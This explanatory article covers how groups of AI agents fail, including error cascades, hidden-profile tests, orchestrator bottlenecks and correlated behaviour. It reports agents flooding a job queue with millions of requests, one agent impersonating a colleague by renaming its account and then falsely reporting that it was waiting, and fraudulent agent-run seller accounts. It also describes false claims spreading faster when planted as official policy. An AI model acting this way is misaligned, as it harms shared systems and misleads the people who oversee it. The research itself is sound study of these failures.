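$$\frac{\sum_f w_{f}\,(1 - w_{f})}{\sum_f w_{f}}$$

An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another scores $(0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9)/1 = 0.18$. An agent that wrote 10% of each of five files scores 0.9, and one whose files contain only its own code scores 0.

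Agents running Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 worked on the same files but merged few of their changes, and the share they merged fell steeply as the groups grew. At 80 agents, the Sonnet 4.6 group opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 group opened 980. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, mainly because they hardly worked together. The typical agent wrote nearly all of the code in its own files, so few changes could conflict. Only the Sonnet 5 groups had both a high merge rate and a fairly high degree of code sharing.

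Dividing a program into separate files is sensible, and human programmers do it too, but someone still has to make the parts fit. If one agent writes the game's combat and another its map, a player's escape from a fight has to work in both. An agent that stays out of the other's files can't make sure that the two versions match. Sharing and merging code wasn't enough either, since Sonnet 5's groups did both and also produced a bad game.

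### When each agent holds one of the decisive facts

A group can also fail when its members have all the information they need between them, as in Anthropic's test with two job candidates. Social psychologists call this a hidden-profile test because the facts that everyone shares hide the better choice.

Suppose four of the shop's agents must choose between two suppliers of hedge trimmers, Ashby and Birch. All four have three facts in favour of Ashby: it is cheaper, delivers faster and gives a longer warranty. Each also has one fact of its own in favour of Birch:

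- The buyer's records show that Birch takes back unsold stock.
- The customer agent's records show that buyers return fewer Birch trimmers.
- The pricing agent has found that no rival nearby sells Birch.
- The orchestrator has a note that Birch's batteries fit the shop's other tools.

If every fact counts equally, Birch wins by four to three, and one agent with all seven facts would choose it. But each of the four starts with three reasons for Ashby and one for Birch, so a vote without discussion goes to Ashby unanimously. During the discussion, the balance shifts slowly:

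| Private facts mentioned so far | Ashby–Birch count for an agent that has mentioned its fact | Count for an agent that hasn't |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 0 | – | 3–1 |
| 1 | 3–1 | 3–2 |
| 2 | 3–2 | 3–3 |
| 3 | 3–3 | 3–4 |
| 4 | 3–4 | – |

Even after three agents have shared their private facts, only the silent agent knows more reasons for Birch than for Ashby. The group reliably gets the right answer only if all four speak up. If each has a 90% chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance of hearing all four facts is $0.9^4 \approx 66\%$. At 80% each, it is 41%. In practice the agents also influence one another. Once three of them have supported Ashby, the fourth may treat the matter as settled and not share its fact.

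Anthropic ran 400 decisions of this general kind for each model, with the agents voting after each discussion. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose the better option, so the models could weigh the evidence, and the groups went wrong in discussion.

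Most models' groups did worse than guessing, which would have been right half the time. The shared facts favoured the wrong option, and discussion too rarely changed the group's choice. In the simple model above, a success rate of 85% corresponds to each agent mentioning its fact 96% of the time, while 17% and 36% correspond to 64% and 77%. A group of four can therefore fail most of the time even when each agent usually mentions its fact. The real scenarios were more complicated than the model, and agents may also have heard a decisive fact and ignored it.

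People have the same weakness. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, in which groups spent much more of their discussion on facts that everyone had than on facts that only one member had. These groups also found the right answer less often than groups whose members all had full information. The evidence for language models also extends beyond Anthropic's scenarios. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), groups of models consistently failed on an initial set of hidden-profile tasks. The paper then presents 65 such tasks, some adapted from studies of people and others generated automatically.

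### Remedies with measured effects

Cemri and colleagues tested two changes to ChatDev on a set of 32 small programs. The original system got 8 right. Clearer role descriptions, which also specified who could end a conversation, raised this to 11. The other version returned work to earlier stages until a senior agent confirmed that the reviewers' points had been dealt with, and it got 13 right. With so few programs, either gain could be partly luck. On a standard set of short coding problems, where ChatDev already scored about 90%, each change added less than two percentage points.

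Some evidence also suggests that telling agents to ask questions helps. In the split puzzles of Sun and colleagues, the four added instructions recovered about 38% of what pairs had lost. One instruction addressed the failure to ask for missing information, but all four were tested together, so we don't know how much that one helped.

Pitre and colleagues compared teams of agents that answered the same questions and differed in only one respect, and found that access to evidence had the largest effect. On questions that require several linked facts, a tool for looking up sources cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly improve results. The larger teams made fewer reasoning errors, but they more often suppressed a correct minority answer or failed to recover after an agent had answered "unknown". Assigning explicit roles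 had no detectable effect. Adding a supervisor made agents switch back and forth between answers less often, but did not reduce failures overall.

These results and Anthropic's prompts for the game suggest that job titles may not help much. ChatDev's improved prompts also concerned roles, but they specified which agent could declare the work finished. In the catalogue example, telling a worker to return each price with the tax rate and the page it came from would probably help more than naming it "head of pricing".

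A monitor can also warn of a bad agreement before it happens. Pitre and colleagues trained a small statistical model on how agents' answers and stated confidence changed from round to round, but not on the text of their messages. It caught 69% of the debates in which agents were about to agree too early, and 60% of its warnings were correct. The researchers didn't test whether acting on the warnings would have improved the answers.

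Making agents trust one another more would not solve the problem. In a hidden-profile test, the group needs to give weight to the one agent with an unfamiliar fact, but as Anthropic points out, the same trust leaves a group open to an agent that is wrong or lying. The shop's orchestrator can have another worker check the source instead of deciding whether to trust the agent. If the customer agent reports that buyers return fewer Birch trimmers, a worker can look in the returns ledger, and the orchestrator can rely on the result whatever the other three agents prefer.

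## How does one agent's mistake spread to the others?

An error cascade is a mistake by one agent that others accept and build on. Suppose the garden shop's buying agent misreads a supplier's page and records in the ledger that plant covers will arrive on 3 November instead of 30 November. The customer agent promises them to customers for the following week, the pricing agent starts a promotion, and the orchestrator cancels a second order that now seems unnecessary. A reviewer that checks these decisions against the ledger will approve all three, because the ledger contains the wrong date.

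### The reliability of a long chain

Small error rates add up over a long task even if no mistake spreads. If a task has 100 steps, needs all of them, and each is right 99% of the time, its chance of success is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

A check after every step that catches nine errors in ten, and leads to a correction each time, cuts the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1%:

$$0.999^{100} \approx 0.90$$

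If the check catches only half of the errors, the chance of success is 61%. A checker that runs on the worker's own model may do no better than that, because it is likely to miss the same errors. Checking also creates work, since a checker that wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps will cause about two needless repeats per run.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that any error makes the run fail. In practice, an early mistake makes later ones more likely, and some mistakes don't matter. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The typical error entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents rarely acted on it. People had already marked the decisive mistake in 88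 of the runs, and the model placed the error's start within one step of that mistake 59% of the time. No person has yet repeated the tracing under the same rules.

### When one error becomes several

Suppose $k$ agents read each wrong output, and each reader accepts it with probability $q$. One error then produces $kq$ new errors on average, those produce $(kq)^2$, and so on. With four readers and a 20% chance of acceptance, $kq = 0.8$, and the error stops spreading after an average of $1/(1-0.8) = 5$ agents are wrong, including the first. If the chance of acceptance rises to 30%, $kq = 1.2$, and each round adds more errors on average than the one before, with about six new errors in the tenth round. Even then, there is a $0.7^4 \approx 24\%$ chance that none of the first four readers accepts the original error, in which case it doesn't spread.

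Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, measured both quantities. They gave a false claim to one of six copies of the model grok-4.3 and varied how many of the others read each copy's messages. The first two results in the table come from 36 tasks and the last from 12 of those tasks.

| Readers per agent | Readers who accepted the claim | New errors in the first round | Other agents wrong at the end |
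| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 2 | 33% | 0.67 | 20% |
| 4 | 33% | 1.33 | 33% |
| 5 | 33% | 1.67 | 33% |

The number of first-round errors grew in proportion to the number of readers, as the formula predicts. However, on average only a third of the other agents ended up wrong, even with $kq$ well above 1. The formula assumes that there are always new readers, but with five readers per agent, every other agent had already read the claim in the first round.

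The outcome can also vary around the formula's average. That average holds whether or not readers decide independently, but the 24% figure assumes they do. Four readers that run on the same model may all accept a claim or all reject it. With $q = 0.3$, they would still produce 1.2 new errors on average, but 70% of mistakes would stop immediately, rather than 24%, and the other 30% would spread to all four readers. The identical acceptance rates in the table may reflect a similar pattern, in which some tasks mislead every reader and others mislead none.

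$q$ is not a fixed number either. An agent may defer to its sources when they all agree, as a small model did in *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026). In one set-up, Qwen 2.5-3B, trained to answer maths questions alongside two peers, got 73.0% right in ordinary tests but 5.4% when both peers were wrong.

Cutting links to stop errors from spreading also makes it harder for agents to correct one another. In a model by Niu and colleagues, each of 32 agents is right 65% of the time on its own and takes a majority vote with its neighbours. An agent needs 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time. In simulations where a third of exposed agents accepted a false claim, the claim reached at least seven agents in 4.6% of runs with 16 neighbours each, and in 19.6% with 30. If two thirds of exposed agents accept such claims, no network in the model is both accurate enough and below the threshold at which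 false claims can spread widely. This conflict arises only if each extra link adds exposure. If a sender divides a fixed amount of communication among its readers, adding readers doesn't bring the network closer to that threshold.

### A false notice in six frameworks

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, published a fuller model in which agents can also drop a false claim. Let $s_i(t)$ be the probability that agent $i$ relies on the claim in round $t$:

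$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_j \bigl(1-\beta\, a_{ij}\, s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is 1 if agent $i$ reads agent $j$'s messages and 0 otherwise, $\beta$ is the chance that one wrong source persuades a reader in one round, and $\delta$ is the chance that an agent drops the claim. The product is the probability that no source persuades agent $i$, which assumes that the sources act independently. A small error grows at first if

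$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta$$

where $\rho(A)$, the spectral radius, measures how strongly the network feeds back into itself. If every agent reads $k$ others, $\rho(A) = k$. The condition is then $k\beta/\delta > 1$, which is the earlier threshold with $\beta/\delta$ in place of $q$.

In a test with five agents that all read one another, the best fit was $\beta = 0.37$ and $\delta = 0.025$. Since $4 \times 0.37 = 1.48$, this group was far above the threshold. But the agents were passing on a meaningless codeword, so $\beta$ measured how readily they repeat text rather than what they believe. The threshold also wrongly implies that one-way chains are safe. A chain has no feedback, so its spectral radius is zero and the condition predicts no growth, yet the codeword reached 92% of the agents in a chain.

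In a more realistic test, the researchers put an outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's standing instructions. They tested groups of three or four agents in six popular frameworks. In five frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, and in the sixth, LangChain, 89% did. Some groups included reviewers, but they didn't stop the notice from spreading.

These figures overstate the danger of an ordinary mistake, because agents treat their standing instructions as authoritative. When the researchers inserted a false claim as an ordinary message, it seldom reached the final product, except in one combination of framework and task, where it did so in 47% of runs. Presenting the claim as company policy or an urgent security fix raised the rate to 77–100% in five frameworks and 32–52% in CrewAI. A mistake seems to spread more easily when it looks official,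 so in the shop, a wrong delivery date in the stock ledger is probably more dangerous than the same date in a message from the buyer.

### Lost and damaged messages

A correct result can also turn into an error on its way to the next agent. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in more than 29,000 runs, with 100 tasks and three models. A program between the agents deleted or delayed messages, replaced them with old ones, changed their content, or removed part of it.

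The faults took effect in 15,882 runs, and 80% of those failed. Among the failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent, meaning that the work continued with no immediate sign of trouble. The share depended on the type of fault:

- 76.2% of failures were silent when part of a message was missing;
- 26.3% were silent when the content had changed;
- none were silent when the final evidence never arrived or came too late.

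A missing report stops the work or triggers an error, but a report with three missing fields still looks like a report. Some of these failures resulted from strict grading, though. In one run, the final answer was correct, but the evaluation counted the run as a failure because required evidence was missing.

The structure of the group greatly affected how often it succeeded under message faults. In the sequential design, a planner passed work to a worker, whose evidence went through a verifier to a final decision-maker. In the hierarchical design, a supervisor delegated the task and received the evidence. The "flat" design was the sequential chain with a direct route added, which sent the worker's evidence to the decision-maker as well as to the verifier. The sequential design succeeded in 3.3% of runs, the hierarchical design in 3.2%, and the flat design in 53.0%.

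When a fault deleted the evidence on its way to the verifier, the extra route raised the success rate by about 66 percentage points. When the fault hit an earlier message, before the two routes divided, the extra route changed the success rate by less than one point. Five of the six kinds of fault in the main experiment occurred at the later stage, so the 53% partly reflects where the researchers chose to put them. The result supports adding a second route, but it is weak evidence about whether a group needs a boss. Switching to a different model rescued at most 4.5% of failed runs, while adding the route rescued 19% to 27%.

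### The orchestrator as a filter and a weak point

Kim and colleagues found that central checking contains errors, with an amplification of 4.4 compared with 17.2 for independent agents. An orchestrator can catch a worker's mistake before anyone else reads it. The 3.2% for a supervised group doesn't contradict this finding, because it concerns cases where the orchestrator is wrong or the evidence never reaches it, so nobody can correct the result.

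Xie and colleagues tested how far a false claim spreads in two frameworks with a central agent. A claim that started with a worker infected 9.7% of the system in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. When the claim started with the central agent, it infected 100% in both.

Some invented numbers show how the two effects combine. Four workers are each wrong 5% of the time, and any uncaught error spoils the result. Without a check, the group fails $1 - 0.95^4 = 18.5\%$ of the time. An orchestrator that catches 80% of the workers' errors lowers each worker's effective rate to 1%. If it also makes a mistake of its own in 5% of runs, the group fails

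$$1 - 0.95 \times 0.99^4 = 8.7\%$$

of the time. The orchestrator has halved the failures and is now the main cause of those that remain. Better workers can lower the rate only to 5%.

Zhu and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they counted failures, tracing about two thirds to the orchestrator, GPT-4o. The share was highest, at 79%, in document retrieval, where the orchestrator often failed to reconcile conflicting reports. Sometimes it noticed a worker's error and rearranged the tasks, but then lost track of its progress and repeated steps or stopped too early. The researchers therefore think some of the failures traced to the orchestrator came from workers' errors that it absorbed. When they replaced the workers' outputs with clean evidence, the main swings in the orchestrator's uncertainty about which worker to choose shrank by more than 80%. Better workers might prevent some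 of the failures attributed to the orchestrator.

A central agent can also fail for reasons unrelated to its judgement. Wang and colleagues examined 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system with an orchestrator and four workers. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter blocked a request from the orchestrator and ended the run. In 25 of these 26, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The public dataset containing these runs attributes the failure to another agent in 21 of them, so any count of which agents caused failures may be unreliable.

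### Learning to discount a lying source

An orchestrator often can't observe the facts itself and has to decide whose reports to believe. Anthropic tested this with four scripted scouts reporting to one listener, which made ten to fifteen decisions per episode, such as which of two routes to take. The scouts' reports partly overlapped, and one scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision. Nobody told the listener that a source might be unreliable, but it could find out because a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

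Anthropic compared the models with two simple rules. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports. "Learn who lies" excludes a scout as soon as its reports contradict those of two others. Suppose the shop has to choose between a courier that takes four days and one that takes five. Two scouts report the second courier's time correctly, but a third falsely reports one day. The average is 3.7 days, so a shop using "trust everyone" picks the slower courier. A shop using "learn who lies" gets five days once it has excluded the third scout, and picks the faster courier.

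As the liar lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy on the routing task fell to about 62%, while Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Newer models generally closed more of the gap in accuracy between trusting everyone and knowing the truth, and the models ranked in the same order in four scenarios. The results are encouraging for the newest models, but the test included three honest scouts whose reports could expose the liar. If three of the shop's agents copied the same wrong delivery date from the ledger, a listener that looked for contradictions would exclude the one agent with the right date. Making agents suspicious of everyone wouldn't solve this either, because groups would do even worse on hidden-profile tests.

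### Checks and records of origin

Wang and colleagues assessed which controls would have applied to each of their 95 failures, without rerunning the tasks to test the controls. A separate judge that read the evidence the agents had ignored would have applied to 74% of the failures. Rechecking beliefs against the environment before acting would have applied to 43%, and recording the source of every stored fact to 38%. Rolling back to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs. It would have fallen short in the others mostly because the plan or the instructions were already wrong, and the agent would have followed them again.

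Checking every agent takes a lot of work, so it helps to know which one to check. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared normal runs with runs containing a planted error and measured how much of the error each agent passed on. Multiplying these shares along a route predicts how much of the error reaches the end. For example, if three agents in a row pass on 90%, 50% and 80% of an error, 36% reaches the end. The full method tracks several types of error at once and adds up what arrives by each route. Its predicted ranking of set-ups by vulnerability had a correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.47 for a regression that left out the individual agents. Giving retrieved evidence to the agent the method singled out raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and used 16% more tokens. The comparison was with no retrieval, so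 some of the gain may come from the evidence itself rather than from choosing the right agent.

Xie and colleagues put a program between the agents that checks claims and records where they came from. It splits each message into single claims, such as "the covers arrive on 3 November", and compares them with a graph of confirmed claims and their sources. The program passes claims that follow from confirmed ones. If a claim contradicts confirmed claims, it holds the message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence. It treats all other claims as uncertain. The fast mode passes uncertain claims on with a warning, the balanced mode verifies those from central agents, and the strict mode verifies all of them.

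The researchers compared this with agents that reviewed their own messages and with AGrail, a guard that accepts or rejects whole messages:

| Method | Runs with a usable result free of the false claim | Tokens per successful run | Time |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Self-review | 32% | 12,749 | 92 seconds |
| Guard on whole messages | 11% | 19,902 | 99 seconds |
| Claim records, fast | 88% | 21,227 | 150 seconds |
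| Claim records, balanced | 91% | 30,844 | 180 seconds |
| Claim records, strict | 93% | 57,610 | 218 seconds |

The guard often kept the false claim out, but it usually stopped the work as well. Self-review's token use looks low only when failed runs are left out. If failed runs use as many tokens as successful ones, a usable result takes about 40,000 tokens with self-review and 24,000 with the fast mode. Strict checking uses more than twice as many tokens as the fast mode and succeeds in five more runs out of every hundred. All three modes would probably do worse in a shop, because the researchers verified claims against a knowledge base they had built themselves.

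Detecting an error isn't enough to stop it from spreading. When the researchers left strict mode's checks running but turned off its blocking of suspect messages, only 3.1% of runs ended without the false claim, compared with 2.2% with no defence, and token use was nearly five times as high. Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in ordinary failures. An agent or tool had flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the orchestrator changed the next action but kept the underlying false assumption.

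### Circuit breakers, second routes and limits

Sending a message back can leave two agents arguing over a claim forever. Xie and colleagues' program therefore has a circuit breaker, a rule that ends an exchange after repeated failures. When the sender has used up its retries, the program drops claims that still contradict the record and passes on uncertain ones with a warning. The work can then continue, but if the record is wrong, the program will drop a true claim that contradicts it. In the shop, a confirmed entry of 3 November would block the correction to 30 November unless someone checked the supplier's page again.

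A second route helps only if the fault doesn't affect it too. Zhou and colleagues tested a system that checked incoming evidence and fetched it again if something was missing or inconsistent. In the sequential design, all 18 runs recovered when only the first delivery was damaged, but none did when the replacement was damaged too. The design with a direct route worked in both cases, but it failed in all 18 runs once the fault reached every path. Fetching the evidence again only after a failed check took 13% to 15% fewer requests in runs without faults than fetching it again every time, and was just as successful. In the shop's case, a second copy of the ledger would repeat the wrong date, but a new visit to the supplier's page could correct it.

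Limits on time and spending cap the damage when every check has failed, though they don't correct the mistake. If the buyer can commit at most £500 without approval, a misread price can't empty the bank account. But a genuine £600 bargain has to wait for the owner. Similarly, a time limit may stop a slow run that is still making progress.

Wang and colleagues describe a run that had clearly stopped making progress. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A rule that ended the run after ten turns without progress would have prevented 71 of those turns, but someone would still have had to change the account name back.

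## What happens when many similar agents act at once?

In a common-cause failure, many agents make the same mistake without passing it to one another. For example, if a thousand garden shops use buying agents that run on the same model, and that model tends to order too much after a frost warning, a single warning can lead all the shops to order too much.

When buyers make independent errors, some order too much and others too little, so most of the errors cancel out. Errors with a common cause are in the same direction, so they add up.

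### How much a small correlation matters

Let each of $N$ agents place an order whose standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, is $\sigma$. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two agents' orders, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The standard deviation of the total is

$$\sigma_{\text{total}} = \sigma\sqrt{N}\,\sqrt{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

The last factor is the amount by which correlation multiplies the swings in total demand. For 1,000 agents and a correlation of 0.1, it is $\sqrt{1 + 999 \times 0.1} \approx 10$, so total demand swings about ten times as widely as it would with independent agents.

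Suppose each shop orders an average of 10 plant covers a week, with a standard deviation of 5. The total averages 10,000 covers whether the agents are independent or correlated, but its standard deviation is about 160 with independent agents and 1,600 with correlated ones. If the totals follow a bell curve, a wholesaler that stocks 10,500 covers runs out in fewer than one week in a thousand with independent agents, and in more than one week in three with correlated ones.

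Adding more agents hardly helps. The number of independent agents that would give the same relative swing is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

For the thousand shops this is 9.9, and with a million shops it would still be only 10.

The formula applies to errors as well as orders. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of copies of one model had an average correlation of 0.68, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten such agents answered 67.6% of questions correctly, no better than the 70.2% for one agent alone.

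### Thirty agents and one branch name

In several experiments, Anthropic observed similar agents making the same choices. In an early version of its fantasy-game test, 30 agents on one model started at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the code) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group to build something impressive, over half of the agents chose a ray tracer, which draws images by following rays of light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects then ran into similar problems, which they could have warned one another about.

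When similar agents make the same choice, the result may be only a duplicate branch name, but it can also do more harm. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. When Anthropic's agents played it repeatedly and could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which ruined their overall scores.

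### Why agents flood a queue

Anthropic also had agents manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, the agents set up background programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

To see why each agent would do this, suppose ten agents compete for a system that accepts one job a minute, chosen at random from the requests it receives.

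1. Each agent sends one request a minute and has a 10% chance of acceptance.
2. One agent switches to 30 requests a second. It now sends 1,800 of the 1,809 requests each minute, and its chance rises to 99.5%.
3. The chance for each of the others falls to 0.06%, so they gain by copying it.
4. Once all ten have switched, each has a 10% chance again. The system receives 18,000 requests a minute instead of 10 and still accepts one job.
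5. An agent that went back to one request a minute would have a 0.006% chance, so none gains by stopping alone.

The agents are in conflict because each is trying to get its own job accepted. Agents on different models would have the same incentive, but copies of one model are likely to find the trick at about the same time. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a conflict outside the laboratory, in which AI companies' crawlers competing for training data have overloaded small code-hosting sites and taken some offline.

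### Two servers and two roads

Agents can also crowd together when spreading out would benefit each of them. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave each of nine agents one job and a last chance to submit it. Server A had room for six jobs and server B for two. Server A had just recovered from a failure, and every agent received the same record of a successful request there.

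The group could have completed eight jobs. With four of the five models tested, nearly every agent chose A, so about six jobs succeeded and B went unused. Switching to B would have raised an agent's chance of success from six in nine to certainty. With the fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the agents favoured B, the small server, and completed 4.9 jobs on average. If each agent had simply chosen independently at random, with a 74% chance of picking A, the group would have averaged 7.4.

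The researchers then added a number to each agent's prompt without explaining its purpose. The table gives the average number of jobs completed.

| Model | No number | Same number for all nine agents | Different numbers |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

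Both conditions with numbers used the same prompts, grouped differently, and the overall share of requests to A barely changed. The gain for Sol and Gemini therefore came from differences within each group. Luna and Haiku agents almost always chose A, whatever number they were given.

Crowding matters only when capacity is tight. The Haiku and Luna groups lost nothing by all choosing A when there were six jobs instead of nine, or when they could submit jobs in a second round.

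*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested a shared message instead. Fifty agents running on GPT-5.4 mini chose between two identical roads every day. If $n$ of the $N$ drivers take a road, the trip lasts $20 + 80n/N$ minutes, so an even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip. When a daily tip named the road that had been less crowded the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes. The researchers then added a warning that many drivers would probably follow the tip. About 96% of the agents stayed on the road the tip had not named, and the average rose to 95 minutes. With 47 drivers on one road and 3 on the other, a driver on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone, yet the pattern lasted for all 100 rounds.

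Twelve groups of 20 people played the same game. Half the groups got the tip and warning, and the other half got the previous day's travel times. Travel times averaged about 62 minutes in both halves. Some people regularly took the emptier road and others regularly avoided it, which may be why the groups stayed balanced. When 5 people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people learned to use the road that the agents avoided, and they averaged 44 minutes while the agents averaged 80.

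### The flash crash of 2010

In markets, a crowd of sellers also changes the price that everyone else reacts to. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by the staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on a share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. As other buyers withdrew, the price fell steeply until an automatic safeguard paused trading in the contract for five seconds. The price then began to recover.

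The crash shows that programs can form a destructive loop even when each follows sensible rules, and that a short pause can break it. It is weaker evidence about common-cause failure, because one firm's unusually large order set it off and the traders used different programs. Language models also take longer to decide than high-frequency trading software. But a thousand copies of one model could together place the kind of large order that a single firm placed in 2010.

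Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in her speech *Agents of change* that agents responding alike to the same trigger could amplify market swings. She said trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks for now, such as research.

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates a market in which AI advisers manage many clients' savings. Automatic rules, such as selling when prices become volatile or when a client's losses reach 15%, drove severe market-wide selling. Spreading the clients over more model providers did almost nothing to reduce it. Combining varied rule settings, trades spread over several days and a limit on the agents' share of trading reduced the measure of severe selling by 63%. The advisers were equations rather than language models. Their differing opinions mostly moved money from one stock to another, so the result might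 not hold if a shared model told every client to leave the market.

### Agent Bazaar

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tested language models as sellers. In a market called "The Crash", five firms sell the same product for 365 days. Each firm pays $1 per unit plus overheads, sets its price daily and goes bankrupt if its cash runs out. Customers compare a few firms and buy from the cheapest, so firms risk undercutting one another until they sell at a loss.

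The results varied widely when each customer compared three firms:

| Model | Firms that went bankrupt | Final price as a multiple of unit cost |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 3.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.9 |

Prices ended high in the first two markets because the surviving firms had little competition left. Each row covers only three runs, or 15 firms. Still, Sonnet's firms were also copies of one model and none of them failed, so identical agents can share a workable strategy as well as a ruinous one.

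Instructing some firms to keep their prices above cost helped when each customer saw only one firm. When customers compared all five, more than 65% of firms went bankrupt with every model, even if all five were instructed this way. This is probably because every customer then goes to the cheapest firm, while the others still pay their overheads and are left with unsold stock.

Karten and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to act as a price-stabilising firm. It practised in 32-day markets, with fewer stabilising partners as more firms survived. Its stability score, which combines bankruptcies and price swings, rose from 0.39 to between 0.62 and 0.64. The survival rate of untrained competitors in the same markets rose from 0% to 68%. Prices settled near $2, about twice the unit cost, so customers paid for some of that stability.

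In the other market, "The Lemon Market", twelve sellers offer used cars to twelve buyers, and one dishonest agent controls several of the seller accounts. It advertises poor cars as good ones and replaces any account whose reputation collapses. With three false accounts, it took less than 5% of sales revenue, and with nine it took 10% to 17%. When it had six accounts, instructing buyers to check prices and reputations against the descriptions cut its share by about 30%. After training, a buyer detected 92% of fraudulent listings, up from 88%.

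The trained model got a combined score of 0.79 for both markets, up from 0.47 before training and the highest of 20 models. Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.60. But the trained model had practised in the same kinds of market it was scored on, against opponents that never adapted. Karten and colleagues also left out correlated demand, so none of their firms faced a sudden rush of similar customers.

### A town where prices hardly moved

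Similar agents can also fail by all doing nothing. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, put 100 agents in a simulation of a lakeside district in Pokhara, Nepal, with 762 businesses. The agents worked and shopped, and some ran businesses, where they could change prices and wages. The researchers compared two-week runs with few tourists to runs in which tourists arrived 12 times as often.

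Business revenue was 4.62 times as high with many tourists as with few. About 1.5 times as many businesses made sales, and each earned about 3.07 times as much. But total wages were only 1.03 times as high, a difference that chance could explain, so wages fell from 90% to 20% of revenue. Owners changed the prices of about a dozen of the 3,981 items on sale, whether tourists were few or many.

Residents also kept nearly all the money given directly to them. Twenty randomly chosen agents received 5,000 rupees each, and 13 simulated days later they still had 97% of it.

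Owners used the price-setting tool only about 18 times per run, out of some 28,000 tool calls. Regmi and colleagues note that the starting menu made prices sticky by design, and they didn't test whether a reminder would have made owners react. The results therefore show only how agents behave when nothing prompts them to reconsider a price, which may not reflect what they are able to do.

Replacing the Qwen model with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b changed every outcome the researchers compared, and median wealth fell by 23%. Removing the agents' memories had no detectable effect on the economy, but with only six pairs of runs, the researchers could have missed a small effect.

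### Would real agents be more varied?

Most of these experiments used copies of one model with nearly the same instructions. Real agents have different owners, histories and models, and Anthropic expects them to vary more than its test groups did. That should make their actions less correlated, but even a small correlation can matter in a large population. With 1,000 agents, a correlation of 0.01 makes the swings in total demand 3.3 times as large as with independent agents.

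Giving agents different histories also helps only if those histories affect their decisions. The drivers choosing between the two roads had their own travel records and slightly different attitudes to lost time, but nearly all of them took the same road.

Using models from different companies may help less than it seems. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Some of this correlation would exist even between dissimilar models, because an unexpected event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) reports that estimates of excess agreement can fall almost to zero, depending on what the analyst counts as independent. Identical wrong answers are better evidence of similarity, and *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated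 Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites two studies in which models from different providers chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict.

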